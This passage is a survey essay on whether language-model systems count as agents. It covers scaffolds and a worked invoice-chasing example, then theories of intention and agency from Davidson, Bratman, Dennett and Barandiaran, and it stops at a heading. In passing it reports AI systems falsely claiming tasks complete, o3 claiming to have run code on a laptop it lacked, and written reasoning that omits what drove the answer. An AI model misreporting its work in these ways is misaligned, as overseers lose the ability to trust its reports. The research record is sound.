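# Whether large language models are agents, and how their capacity to act compares with that of office workers

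## What is a language model, and what makes it able to act?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. At first people mostly asked these products questions and read the answers. Companies have since connected the models to email, file stores, databases and web browsers, and sell the result as an "AI agent" that can take over part of an office worker's job. In older uses of the word "agent", philosophers commonly mean a being that acts for reasons, economists and lawyers mean a party that acts on another's behalf, and computer scientists mean nearly anything that takes in information and responds to it. Whether a language model is an agent therefore depends on which sense is meant. It also depends on what "the language model" refers to, since several parts of a product such as Claude could be called that. Researchers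 can measure how well such a product does office work without settling whether it is an agent.

### Predicting text

The network works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "this invoice is thirty days", "overdue" would get a high probability and "purple" hardly any. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe how a lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, a stack of layers repeatedly revises those numbers, and a final step converts the result into probabilities. Some layers, called attention layers, carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Software then draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

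Developers start from random parameters and adjust them on trillions of tokens of text, a stage known as pre-training. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the quantity that training pushes up:

Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the i-th token of the training text, k is the number of preceding tokens the network can use, and Θ stands for the parameters. The sum rises when the network gives more probability to the token that actually came next in the text. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or goals outside the text, but it indirectly rewards a good deal of learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 needs the rules of long multiplication, and that one continuing a story about two colleagues seeking the same promotion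 needs some model of what each of them wants.

After pre-training, a network continues documents. Developers turn it into an assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue and having the network write the assistant's turns, and they then train it further on such dialogues. Van Duijn and colleagues divide this later training into stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns from examples of instructions carried out well, and it learns to use tools at this stage. Preference tuning rewards the kind of answer that people rate highly. Developers also reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them.

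### From text to action

After training, the network still produces only text. Software called a scaffold turns the text into action by running the model in a loop and carrying out its requests. Engineers also call this software a harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the two words for different parts of the software, but here "scaffold" means all of it.

A scaffold first assembles the text that the model will read. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a small research prototype, this text consists of standing instructions (the "system prompt"), a description of the task and a record of earlier steps. The model also needs a list of the available tools, each with a name, a description and its required parameters. It then generates either ordinary prose or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and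 fills in the parameters. The remaining steps are simple. In the sample code in *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups, the software finds the named tool, runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, up to five times, until a reply contains no tool call.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Positions within the window are densely connected. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's leading ones, draws on 64,000 separate links to the previous hundred positions when it predicts what follows its 101st token. Apart from the text in the window, the model has only what it stored in its parameters during training, and ordinary use does not change those. The scaffold therefore has to supply the facts of the assignment again at every call, and *SkVM* (2026) lists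 deciding how much history to keep as one of the scaffold's tasks.

The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit set by the programmers. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) documents that a loop without an effective limit can keep making calls indefinitely.

Many practitioners treat the loop as the defining feature. The programmer Simon Willison prefers to define an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* does not count a system without a loop as an agent. But usage in the industry is looser. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in its guide *Building effective agents* that some customers use the word only for fully autonomous systems, while others apply it to software that follows a prescribed sequence.

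### Chasing an invoice

Suppose a wholesaler instructs a language-model system to chase every invoice more than thirty days overdue. The scaffold puts this instruction into the context window, along with the firm's credit rules and descriptions of four tools for searching the ledger, looking up customers, sending emails and adding notes to accounts.

The model's first output is a ledger search. The scaffold runs it and returns eleven rows to the model, including invoice 1047, for £2,300, thirty-four days late. An accounts clerk would run the same search but would also know things that aren't in the ledger, such as that this customer always pays on the fifth of the month, or that the goods arrived damaged and the sales manager promised a credit note over the phone. The system can use such facts only if somebody wrote them down where a tool can reach them and the model calls the tool to fetch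 them. Systems differ greatly in what they store from one run to the next.

Next the model drafts eleven reminders. It probably differs least from the clerk here, apart from being faster, though the clerk might phone the largest debtor instead of writing.

The model then calls the email tool eleven times, and one message bounces. A program with a fixed sequence of steps would stop here or skip the customer, unless its programmer had foreseen the problem. In a loop, the error message enters the context window, and the model can search the customer file for a second address and try again. Most clerks would ask someone before sending a sharp letter to a customer who brings in a third of the firm's sales, if only because they would have to explain it afterwards. Scaffolds can also pause for human approval, as the passage Willison quotes from Anthropic's guide provides, but either a programmer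 has to set the checkpoint beforehand or the model has to generate the question itself.

Finally, the model logs the reminders and writes a closing message that eleven were sent, which may be false. In an experiment by Shapira and others, systems reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed that they were not. Van Duijn and colleagues, who mention this experiment, observe that people often check from habit whether a task is really done, whereas designers have to build such checks into the software.

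The run then ends. If a customer writes back on Thursday to dispute the amount, the clerk is at her desk, but the system does nothing until a timer or the incoming email causes the scaffold to start a new run with a new context window.

### Network, persona and system

Three things in this story could be the agent. The first is the trained network. The second is the persona, the character the network writes as, which here is a courteous credit controller. The third is the whole language-model system, which consists of the network, scaffold, tools and stored notes. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, distinguish in much the same way between the model, "the Assistant" and the product that people use.

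In everyday talk, people use "it" for the network, the system and the persona without distinguishing them, though a sentence that is true of one is often false of another. "It sent the reminder" is true of the system, but the network only produced text, which would have reached nobody if the email tool had been disconnected. "It is polite" describes the persona, since the same network will write as a burnt-out employee if the prompt calls for one, an example from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*.

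The network alone does not even answer requests. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a user's turn, the network did not write a poem. It continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file, and went on to fill in the file's metadata.

A model can also claim an action that the system did not take. In earlier testing cited by Marks and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. The claim suits the persona, since a human programmer might well write it, but the system had no laptop. Similarly, if a model tells an employer "I have checked the bank statement", the sentence is good evidence about the persona, but it is evidence about the system only if the log contains the tool call.

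Philosophers draw even finer distinctions. Beckmann and Butlin defend the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of the hardware. David Chalmers, whose view they discuss, favours the thread of the conversation, which continues even if the provider switches models halfway. He rejects the bare network because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and varies so much in behaviour between contexts that no single description of its character fits.

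A harder dispute is whether the network underneath the persona has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one end, the network is an alien actor that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. The cat poem favours the second view, but another experiment fits it less well. The researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless sum about dice, and tails meant a program to poison a city's water. They then let the network complete the *user's* sentence announcing the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty variants, the trained model leaned towards the outcome that the Assistant prefers, while the same network before post-training typically stayed near even odds. So the Assistant's preferences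 had spread into text that the Assistant does not speak. This falls far short of showing a hidden planner, and Marks and colleagues do not think their evidence settles the dispute, but it makes it harder to believe that the network is perfectly neutral.

The right candidate depends on the question. Talk of beliefs, desires and intentions fits the persona most naturally. For a comparison with office workers, the right candidate is the system, because an employer gets the system's work.

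### Why a thermostat qualifies

The standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The invoice system meets this definition. In *Agents*, Willison cites a suggestion by the writer Chip Huyen that tools which only read are sensors and tools which write are actuators (effectors), which makes the ledger search a sensor and the email tool an actuator. The definition is broad enough to cover a thermostat too, with a thermometer as its sensor and a switch as its effector. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots.

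Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, noted that if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, then every program is an agent. They proposed a stricter definition, in which an autonomous agent belongs to an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not meet this definition because it runs once and its output does not normally alter its next input. The invoice system meets it if it runs every Monday, since reminders bring in payments and payments change the ledger. The thermostat also meets it, as Franklin and Graesser acknowledge. It senses the heat that it switched on, and "its own agenda" does not exclude it because they allow a software agent's goals to come from its designer.

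Van Duijn and colleagues add that an agent uses feedback to adapt how it acts, which excludes the ordinary thermostat. A table in their textbook lists agency as "largely absent" from a bare language model and partly present in a model with a scaffold, though they mark these verdicts as debated. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that Russell and Norvig assume artificial systems are agents without defending the assumption. Russell and Norvig do say, in a line that Franklin and Graesser quote, that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems" and does not divide the world into agents and everything else. The notion is harmless as a tool, but it puts the clerk, the invoice system and the thermostat in one class, and all the differences worth arguing about are within that class.

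Some of those differences are measurable capacities. Planning means choosing and ordering steps towards a result, and revising them when one fails. Memory means retaining what happened earlier and using it later. Tool use covers the ledger search and the email, and in other systems, operating ordinary office programs on a screen. Goal persistence means keeping to an assigned goal through a long task, despite obstacles and distractions. It is only worth testing in something that could stray from its goal, which a thermostat cannot do.

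The size of the work matters as much as the capacity to act. A task is a single assignment, such as chasing this month's overdue invoices. A project is a set of tasks with one deliverable, such as clearing up two years of unpaid accounts before an audit. A job is a continuing role with responsibilities, and much of the clerk's job is working out what the tasks are. For example, she notices without being asked to look that the late payers all came through the same salesman. Reliability on single tasks does not carry over unchanged to larger work. If a system gets each task right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody catches them, it would complete a project of twenty tasks without a mistake about 36% of the time.

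## Do language models act on beliefs, desires and intentions?

An accounts clerk writes to a late payer because she wants the firm to get its money and believes a reminder will help, and she would give that reason if asked. A thermostat acts for no reason of its own. Many philosophers have put the boundary of agency somewhere near this difference.

### Acting for a reason

Modern discussion starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. They share a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* calls the "standard conception", on which the unintentional things a person does count as actions because of something she does intentionally. For example, someone who switches on a light may alert a burglar she didn't know was there. Alerting him is still her action, because she switched on the light intentionally. Anscombe and Davidson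 also held that acting intentionally means acting for a reason, and that a reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it.

Davidson and Anscombe disagreed about whether the reason for an action causes it. Davidson thought it does. People often have several reasons for what they did but acted on only one, and in his view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, only causation can distinguish that one from the others. The clerk may have two reasons to write to the late payer, that the firm is short of cash and that he was rude to her on the phone. For Davidson, the one she acted on is the one that caused her to write. Anscombe rejected the causal view. For her, an action is intentional if the question "Why?", taken as a request for reasons, applies to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), she appears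 to account for intention without treating it as a mental state.

Most philosophers of action sided with Davidson. On their "standard theory", behaviour is an intentional action if mental states that make sense of it caused it in the right way. One of Davidson's own examples shows why "in the right way" is needed. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally. Philosophers still argue about how to rule out such cases.

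A language-model system would satisfy the standard theory if it had internal states that represent a goal and the relevant facts, and if those states produced its output because of what they represent. An explanation that the system writes afterwards is weak evidence of such states, because a model can write fluently about reasons it never had, just as it can about events that never happened. OpenAI's o3, for example, produced a false account of running code on its own laptop.

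### Settling on a plan

Davidson later conceded that his first account left out intentions that no one has acted on yet. Someone can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action for her reasons to explain. Michael Bratman (1984) starts from this kind of case in *Two Faces of Intention*. He argues that people are "planning creatures" who settle in advance what they will do, sometimes by choosing between options they find equally attractive. Desires don't settle what people will do. A man can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but he would be irrational if he intended to do both.

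An agent can also try to do something without intending to do it. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player playing two video games, one with each hand. The player knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each shot is difficult, so he sensibly aims at both. He can't rationally intend to hit both, and he has no reason to prefer one target, so Bratman concludes that he need not intend to hit either, even though he tries hard at each. A language-model system that starts two incompatible repairs and keeps whichever works first is in the same position. Its attempts are purposeful, but they don't show that it is committed to either repair.

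Bratman (1987) developed the idea into a planning theory, in which intentions are parts of larger, incomplete plans. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a plan governs what the planner does next, and she needs a special reason to drop it. It starts out sketchy, and she has to fill in the steps when the time comes. It also has to fit her other plans and her beliefs. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman adds that much of a plan's stability is habit, since people often don't deliberate about whether to reopen a decision.

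The theory has informed artificial intelligence research for decades. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches an artificial agent that has limited time to think and whose plans serve largely to limit how much more reasoning it has to do. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formalizes commitment by specifying when an agent may drop a goal.

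By these standards, a system needs more than the ability to write a plan. Suppose the invoice system decides on Monday to give a customer until Friday to pay. On Tuesday it should treat the question as closed, look for ways to carry out the decision, and reopen it only for a good reason, such as news that the customer has gone bankrupt. Nothing in the loop keeps the question closed, because the network computes each output afresh from the text the scaffold supplies. Any tendency to stick to the decision has to come from the stored plan and from how training has taught the network to treat plans.

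### Treating it as if it had reasons

Daniel Dennett required less of a thing's inner workings. To take his "intentional stance" toward something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, if this works, and works better than treating the thing as a physical system or a designed device, then the thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no further inner fact to find. The stance adds little for a thermostat, since anyone who knows about the thermometer and the switch can already predict everything it does.

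A language-model system therefore only needs to behave in ways that make the stance worth adopting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious obstacle on this view to attributing intentional agency to artificial systems. But most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who require the right internal states as well as successful predictions. It is far from obvious whether artificial systems have such states.

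### The Valentine's party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing AI systems have beliefs, desires and intentions. The claim about beliefs and desires is a premise of their larger thesis that such systems may have lives that can go well or badly. These systems keep observations, goals and plans in text files, which a language model reads before it decides what to do. They don't make the claim for a language model on its own, whose desires may not be stable enough for it to count as an agent.

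Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) built for *Generative Agents*. Its twenty-five characters ran on GPT-3.5. Each began with a paragraph of biography, so that John Lin was a pharmacist who loved his family and his son Eddy a musician. The software then took each character through three operations:

- **Observing.** It recorded what happened around the character as English sentences in a file called the memory stream. Because the file grew long, the software retrieved only the entries that seemed important or relevant to the moment.
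- **Reflecting.** A few times per simulated day, the model read recent entries and drew general conclusions from them, such as "I like music". These went into the file too.
- **Planning.** The model wrote a plan for each day from the character's description and a summary of the day before, and it could revise the plan as things happened.

Park's team gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the goal of holding a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, and three of them passed the invitation on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal, little connects these conversations or explains why a party took shape.

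Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then apply the main theories of belief and desire to Isabella. Robert Stalnaker holds, roughly, that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Isabella had such dispositions. Jerry Fodor sets a stricter test, requiring states that have content and causal powers and that largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in Isabella's file have content, and the software makes them influence what she does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such a system has a "language of thought", Fodor's term for the medium in which minds represent things, and that this language is English. They allow that theories tying belief to conscious experience might count Isabella as a borderline case at best, and that theories defining belief by the workings of human psychology might exclude her.

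The argument is strongest on Fodor's first two conditions, because anyone can read the files. The party is mixed evidence on whether the characters behave as everyday psychology predicts. Park and colleagues report that twelve characters received invitations and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three explained in interviews that they were busy. The other four expressed interest in the party but had not planned to go. People do this too, but in Bratman's terms those four had at most a desire to attend, although the software gave each of them a place to write down an intention.

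### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest describing such behaviour as the model playing a character. In their example, the game of twenty questions, an honest human player picks an object at the start and answers questions about it, whereas a model will say it has thought of something when it has picked nothing. If the user regenerates its final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. On their account, the model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

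The game shows that a model's claims about its intentions can be false, since the character claimed to have chosen an object when it had not. A scaffold could easily make the choice hold by having the model write the object in a hidden file before the first question and read the file before every answer. The lack of commitment in this game therefore belongs to the model on its own, and a system with stored notes need not have this problem. Shanahan and his co-authors also warn that role play can do real harm. A model that is only playing a character trying to survive can still send real emails if it has an email tool.

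Jacob Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models learn to portray characters by predicting text written by people with beliefs and goals. A network can better predict how a document continues if it works out what the writer thinks and wants. The training text contradicts itself, so a network that has learned all of it needn't have one coherent set of beliefs. But given the opening of a pamphlet against vaccination, it can represent the pamphleteer's beliefs and continue in line with them, and it can do the same for a doctor's reply. On this account, the states inside the network that resemble beliefs and goals may belong to a writer it is modelling.

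This bears on an objection that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise to their own view. A novelist who carefully works out what each of her characters would do seems to give them beliefs and desires of the same functional kind as Isabella's. They answer with the example of a marionette, whose movements, however lifelike, always have an explanation that involves the puppeteer's thoughts about those movements. They propose that a thing has no mental states of its own if all its behaviour has an explanation of this kind. They therefore deny that fictional characters and Microsoft have mental states of their own.

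Their condition counts against a persona's agency only if the network producing the persona has mental states. If the network has beliefs about what a courteous credit controller would write next, the credit controller is a puppet, and any agency lies with the network. If the network has no mental states and only computes probabilities, there is no puppeteer. People who dismiss language models as mere prediction therefore cannot also use the marionette comparison to deny that personas are agents. The problem is smaller for the whole language-model system, because the network is part of that system rather than an outside controller.

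### A test without beliefs

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, leave beliefs and desires out of their test, since a definition built on them would exclude most animals. They start from the idea that some things are *up to* an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair. Exploring is not similarly up to a Mars rover, because people prescribed what it does.

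In this model, what an agent does depends on its accessible history (what that individual has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which can grow) and its environment. Its actions change all three in turn. An agent must also form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may then try the stone on everything it finds.

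Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that current language models are not agents yet. Coscientist, a system that Boiko and colleagues built on GPT-4 in 2023, planned and ran real chemistry experiments, but it had four fixed modules and its memory reset after each experiment. The Smallville characters had histories and made new plans when they accepted Isabella's invitation. The two researchers accept that these characters, despite retrieving wrong memories and inventing events, fit the model inside the simulation. Park's team claimed less for the characters, comparing them to animated Disney figures, which can be believable without having "genuine agency".

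Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining Smallville's memory with Coscientist's access to the world, and thought systems meeting their conditions might already exist by the time their paper appeared. One of their examples, the Minecraft-playing system Voyager, stored each skill it worked out and used it to build later ones, which is a step towards an adaptive repertoire. An invoice system that keeps notes between runs and writes small programs for itself would have both a history and a growing repertoire.

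It is harder to judge whether the invoice system acquires new goals, because the paper's examples imply different standards. If a character acquires a new goal by accepting an invitation, then the invoice system acquires one when an email bounces and it looks for another address. But the monkey's new goal goes beyond the food it was after. By that standard, the invoice system would have to adopt a goal that its assignment did not call for, and its owner would probably regard that as a fault.

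### Looking inside

The arguments so far rest on how systems behave or how engineers designed them. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, two models with public parameters. They were testing for one of a list of possible indicators of consciousness. This indicator requires agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, together with a strong tendency to revise beliefs by monitoring one's own thinking. They do not claim that either model is conscious.

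Their experiments set up a conflict between two answers. A prompt might state that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital of France. The model reasons in writing and ends with a final answer, which the researchers treat as its action. To find out which answer dominates along the way, they take the list of numbers that the network has computed at some layer and position and insert it into a separate run of the same network, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the network goes on to write about Paris, that counts as a hit for Paris. The score for a candidate b over a stretch of reasoning g is the share of hits:

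BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢˡ, b)

Here hᵢˡ is the list of numbers at position i and layer l, ψ is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, |g| is the number of positions and L is the number of layers. In practice the researchers used only a band of middle and upper layers, and only positions where at least one of the two candidates appeared. The true answer's lead is its score minus the false answer's score. The table shows the median lead on factual questions that the models normally answer correctly.

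| What the prompt contained besides the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral sentence that mentions the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, credited to a reliable source such as an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
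| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The second row is the most useful control. Merely mentioning the false answer, as in "New York is a city", changes the score much less than claiming that New York is the capital of France. The internal state therefore depends on what the prompt asserts and, to a lesser degree, on who asserts it, roughly as a belief should.

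The score also matched the final answer. That alone would be weak evidence, because a model that has just written several sentences in favour of Paris will have internal states that encode Paris anyway. So the researchers took an internal state that encoded the losing candidate and added it repeatedly to the computation for the rest of the reasoning. When the model had to give its final answer, they measured how much more strongly it favoured one candidate than the other as the next token. This margin moved as intended in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on model, task and direction, compared with 50% by chance. However, a model may still write "Paris" after its margin over the other candidate shrinks.

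To test self-monitoring, researchers showed each model thirty questions labelled 1, 2 or 3. The labels recorded how dominant one of the answers had been in that model's own internal states, but the prompt did not explain this. The model then had to label new questions, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma got 42–48% right on factual questions and 39–43% on pronoun puzzles, such as what "it" refers to in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". Llama got 46–54% right on factual questions but only 34–35% on the puzzles, hardly better than guessing. The researchers then inserted an internal state encoding the false answer while leaving the text unchanged. On factual questions, Gemma's share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47%, so it cannot have been relying on the wording alone. On the puzzles, the same intervention had no effect on Llama.

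In this work, "belief" means less than it usually does. A state from which one can decode "Paris" is not yet the belief that Paris is the capital of France, and giving a one-word answer is a very small action. The question supplied the goal, so the experiments do not test for desires or intentions. The models could partly report their own states, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave open how the models might use such monitoring to revise beliefs, which the indicator requires, and they call this part of the evidence preliminary. They also cite Andreas in support of viewing language models as agents, although he argues that the models represent agents. A network could represent "Paris" as the belief of an author it is modelling. Still, the intervention supports the part of Davidson's picture in which states with content help to bring about the output, at least in two models that are small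 by current standards.

### Does the plan do anything?

A written plan is easier to study than a hidden state, because anyone can open the file and change it. Suppose the invoice system writes "start with the largest debts" and then does so. The scaffold put the plan into the context window, so the plan could have caused the choice. But the ledger may list the largest debts first, and the system might have started there even without the plan, in which case the plan matched the action but didn't cause it.

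The evidence is mixed. Judges found the characters in Smallville less believable when Park and colleagues switched off the software's planning or reflection. This shows that planning contributes something, but the judges rated the characters' interview answers, not whether they carried out their plans. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can be misleading. They gave models sample questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern.

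To test whether a plan causes a system's actions or only accompanies them, an experimenter has to vary the plan independently of the facts that prompted it. Bratman's equally attractive options are well suited to this. Suppose it makes no difference whether the system starts with the largest debts or the oldest. The experimenter chooses the order by flipping a coin, writes it into the plan file and begins a new run. Other runs have no plan. The plan affected the order of work if the system follows whichever order is in the file, and had no effect if the order is the same with either plan and with none.

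The plan would also have to affect behaviour through its meaning, or the case would resemble the climber's. The word "urgent" in a plan might make every letter sharper, even if the full sentence is "none of these is urgent". If the plan's meaning matters, behaviour should change when that meaning is reversed but not when the plan is only reworded. The neutral mention of New York in the experiments with Llama and Gemma is a control of this kind for beliefs.

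A system could still pass both tests by following whatever instructions are in its file. An intention in Bratman's sense must also persist despite small temptations but yield to serious reasons. Halfway through the work, the experimenter could offer a slight advantage for switching to the other order, and in other runs a large one. A system that switches for the slight advantage has a forecast of its own behaviour but little commitment to it, while one that refuses even the large advantage is following a script. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested neither case, since their models gave only one answer and had no course of action to keep to.

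### In the eye of the observer

Dennett's approach does not strictly require looking inside the system, as long as treating it as an agent predicts what it does better than rival descriptions do. The urge to describe something as an agent is not evidence that it is one, since people readily see motives even in simple shapes moving on a screen, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944.

We can often predict what the invoice system will do in ordinary use by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Someone who assumes that the system wants the money collected and can tell that the email bounced will expect it to look for another address. Predicting this from the network's parameters would be hopeless. The approach fails in other cases. Someone using it would wrongly predict that a model playing twenty questions will name the same object each time the user regenerates the answer,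 and that the unformatted request for a poem about cats will produce a poem. In both cases, thinking of the model as a device for continuing documents gives better predictions.

Realists object that agency requires more than successful prediction, since a marionette's movements may be easy to predict from the wishes of the character it portrays. Another objection is that agency would depend on the observer's ignorance, because an engineer who could calculate every output would not need to mention beliefs. Dennett replied that such an observer would miss something real. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone but would not see that many different movements would have counted as placing the same order. Likewise, the system could word the reminder about invoice 1047 in many ways, and an engineer who only calculated its outputs would not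 see that they all count as the same reminder.

Ascribing mental states to a language model is a matter of degree, and an ascription can be right about one thing and wrong about another. Suppose a manager says that the system "thinks the account is settled". She can test this by checking whether it stops sending reminders. But if the account is still open, the system is not answerable for the mistake merely because its behavior is predictable. She also cannot safely assume that it will tell her when it changes its mind, as a colleague would.

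## Does an agent need a self, or something at stake?

If the accounts clerk forgets to chase invoice 1047, she may have to explain herself to her manager, and she could lose her job if it happens often enough. The invoice system faces no consequences for the same mistake. Some philosophers think that something with nothing to lose can't be an agent, even if it plans well and people can easily predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Other critics object that a language-model system has no stable identity, or that none of its choices are its own.

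### What a bacterium has

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) compared definitions from robotics, biology and software. They found a common core: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They drew three conditions for agency from this definition.

One proposed condition for agency is individuality, which means that an agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A living cell makes its own membrane and keeps replacing its own parts, so it is a unit whether or not anyone groups those parts together.

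Another is interactional asymmetry, which means that the agent is the source of the activity. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either, because they would hardly distinguish a diver in mid-air from someone who fell off the same cliff. So Barandiaran and his co-authors ask only that the agent sometimes changes the terms of the interaction:

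dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. Each changes depending on both, under a set of conditions Q, such as solid ground underfoot. The agent can alter some of these conditions, written p, during a limited time T. The diver does so when she pushes off from the rock, and after that she falls under gravity. The environment has no matching equation because it doesn't typically alter the conditions in this way.

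The remaining condition is normativity, which means that an agent acts according to its own norms and can fail by them. A planet doesn't meet this condition because it can't fail to obey gravity. Neither does a Parkinson's tremor, which comes from the patient's own body but isn't an attempt at anything. A bacterium meets the condition because it falls apart unless it finds food, so sugar is good for it whatever an observer thinks.

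The table applies these conditions to some test cases. The last row gives the conclusion Barandiaran and Almendros reached about language models in *Transforming Agency* (2024).

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norms of its own? | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
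| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | Partly | No | No |

None of this restricts agency to living things. Barandiaran and Almendros think a network of habits can also keep itself going. For example, someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher remains one by struggling to write a good paper.

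### Why language models fail the conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros question whether a language model is an individual. They argue that people make it and keep it running, and that nothing it writes sustains it. They also find it hard to say which part would be the individual, because the transformer is a fixed set of operations, the numbers passing through it change with every input, and the hardware works the same way whatever program is running.

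Scaffolds make the most difference to whether the system is the source of its activity. A bare model produces output only when prompted, and then, as Barandiaran and Almendros put it, rolls downhill to the next output. They list five kinds of addition that developers use to make it more like an agent: longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and exchanges between several models. They compare the model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and runs his life from notes and photographs. A model that reads its own earlier output can write a plan that partly determines what it does next. With tools, the invoice system can put a customer on a list for weekly reminders, which changes the terms on which it will deal with that customer later, much as the diver changes hers when she leaves the rock. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such additions make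 the system more the source of its activity, but they think it still lacks individuality and norms of its own.

They give two main reasons for denying that a language model has its own norms. A model is in no danger of falling apart if it acts badly, and engineers chose the measure of error that training reduces. It also doesn't notice its mistakes on its own, though it can often find errors in its earlier output when someone asks.

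The point about mistakes is the weaker of the two. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe how developers now build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, and the invoice system can look for a second address without being asked when a reminder bounces. But the system corrects itself by a standard someone else set, and it would be no worse off if every customer refused to pay.

They therefore distinguish actions from operations. An operation is a sequence of events that an observer can interpret as leading to some end, while an action gets its purpose from the agent that performs it. On this view, sending a reminder is an action when the clerk does it and an operation when the system does it. They reserve "task" for work that can be either.

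Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that other theories give a different answer. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, language models easily qualify. Their verdict therefore depends on accepting the three conditions, of which individuality is the most doubtful. Nearly everyone would agree that an agent must be distinct from its environment, but Barandiaran and colleagues also require the agent to draw that distinction itself. They argue that if an observer draws it, something must establish the observer's identity too, and if that takes another observer, the explanation never ends. This shows that some things must have an identity of their own, but not that every agent must, since the explanation can end with the first observer who has one, such as the engineer who set up the invoice system.

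### Goals from elsewhere

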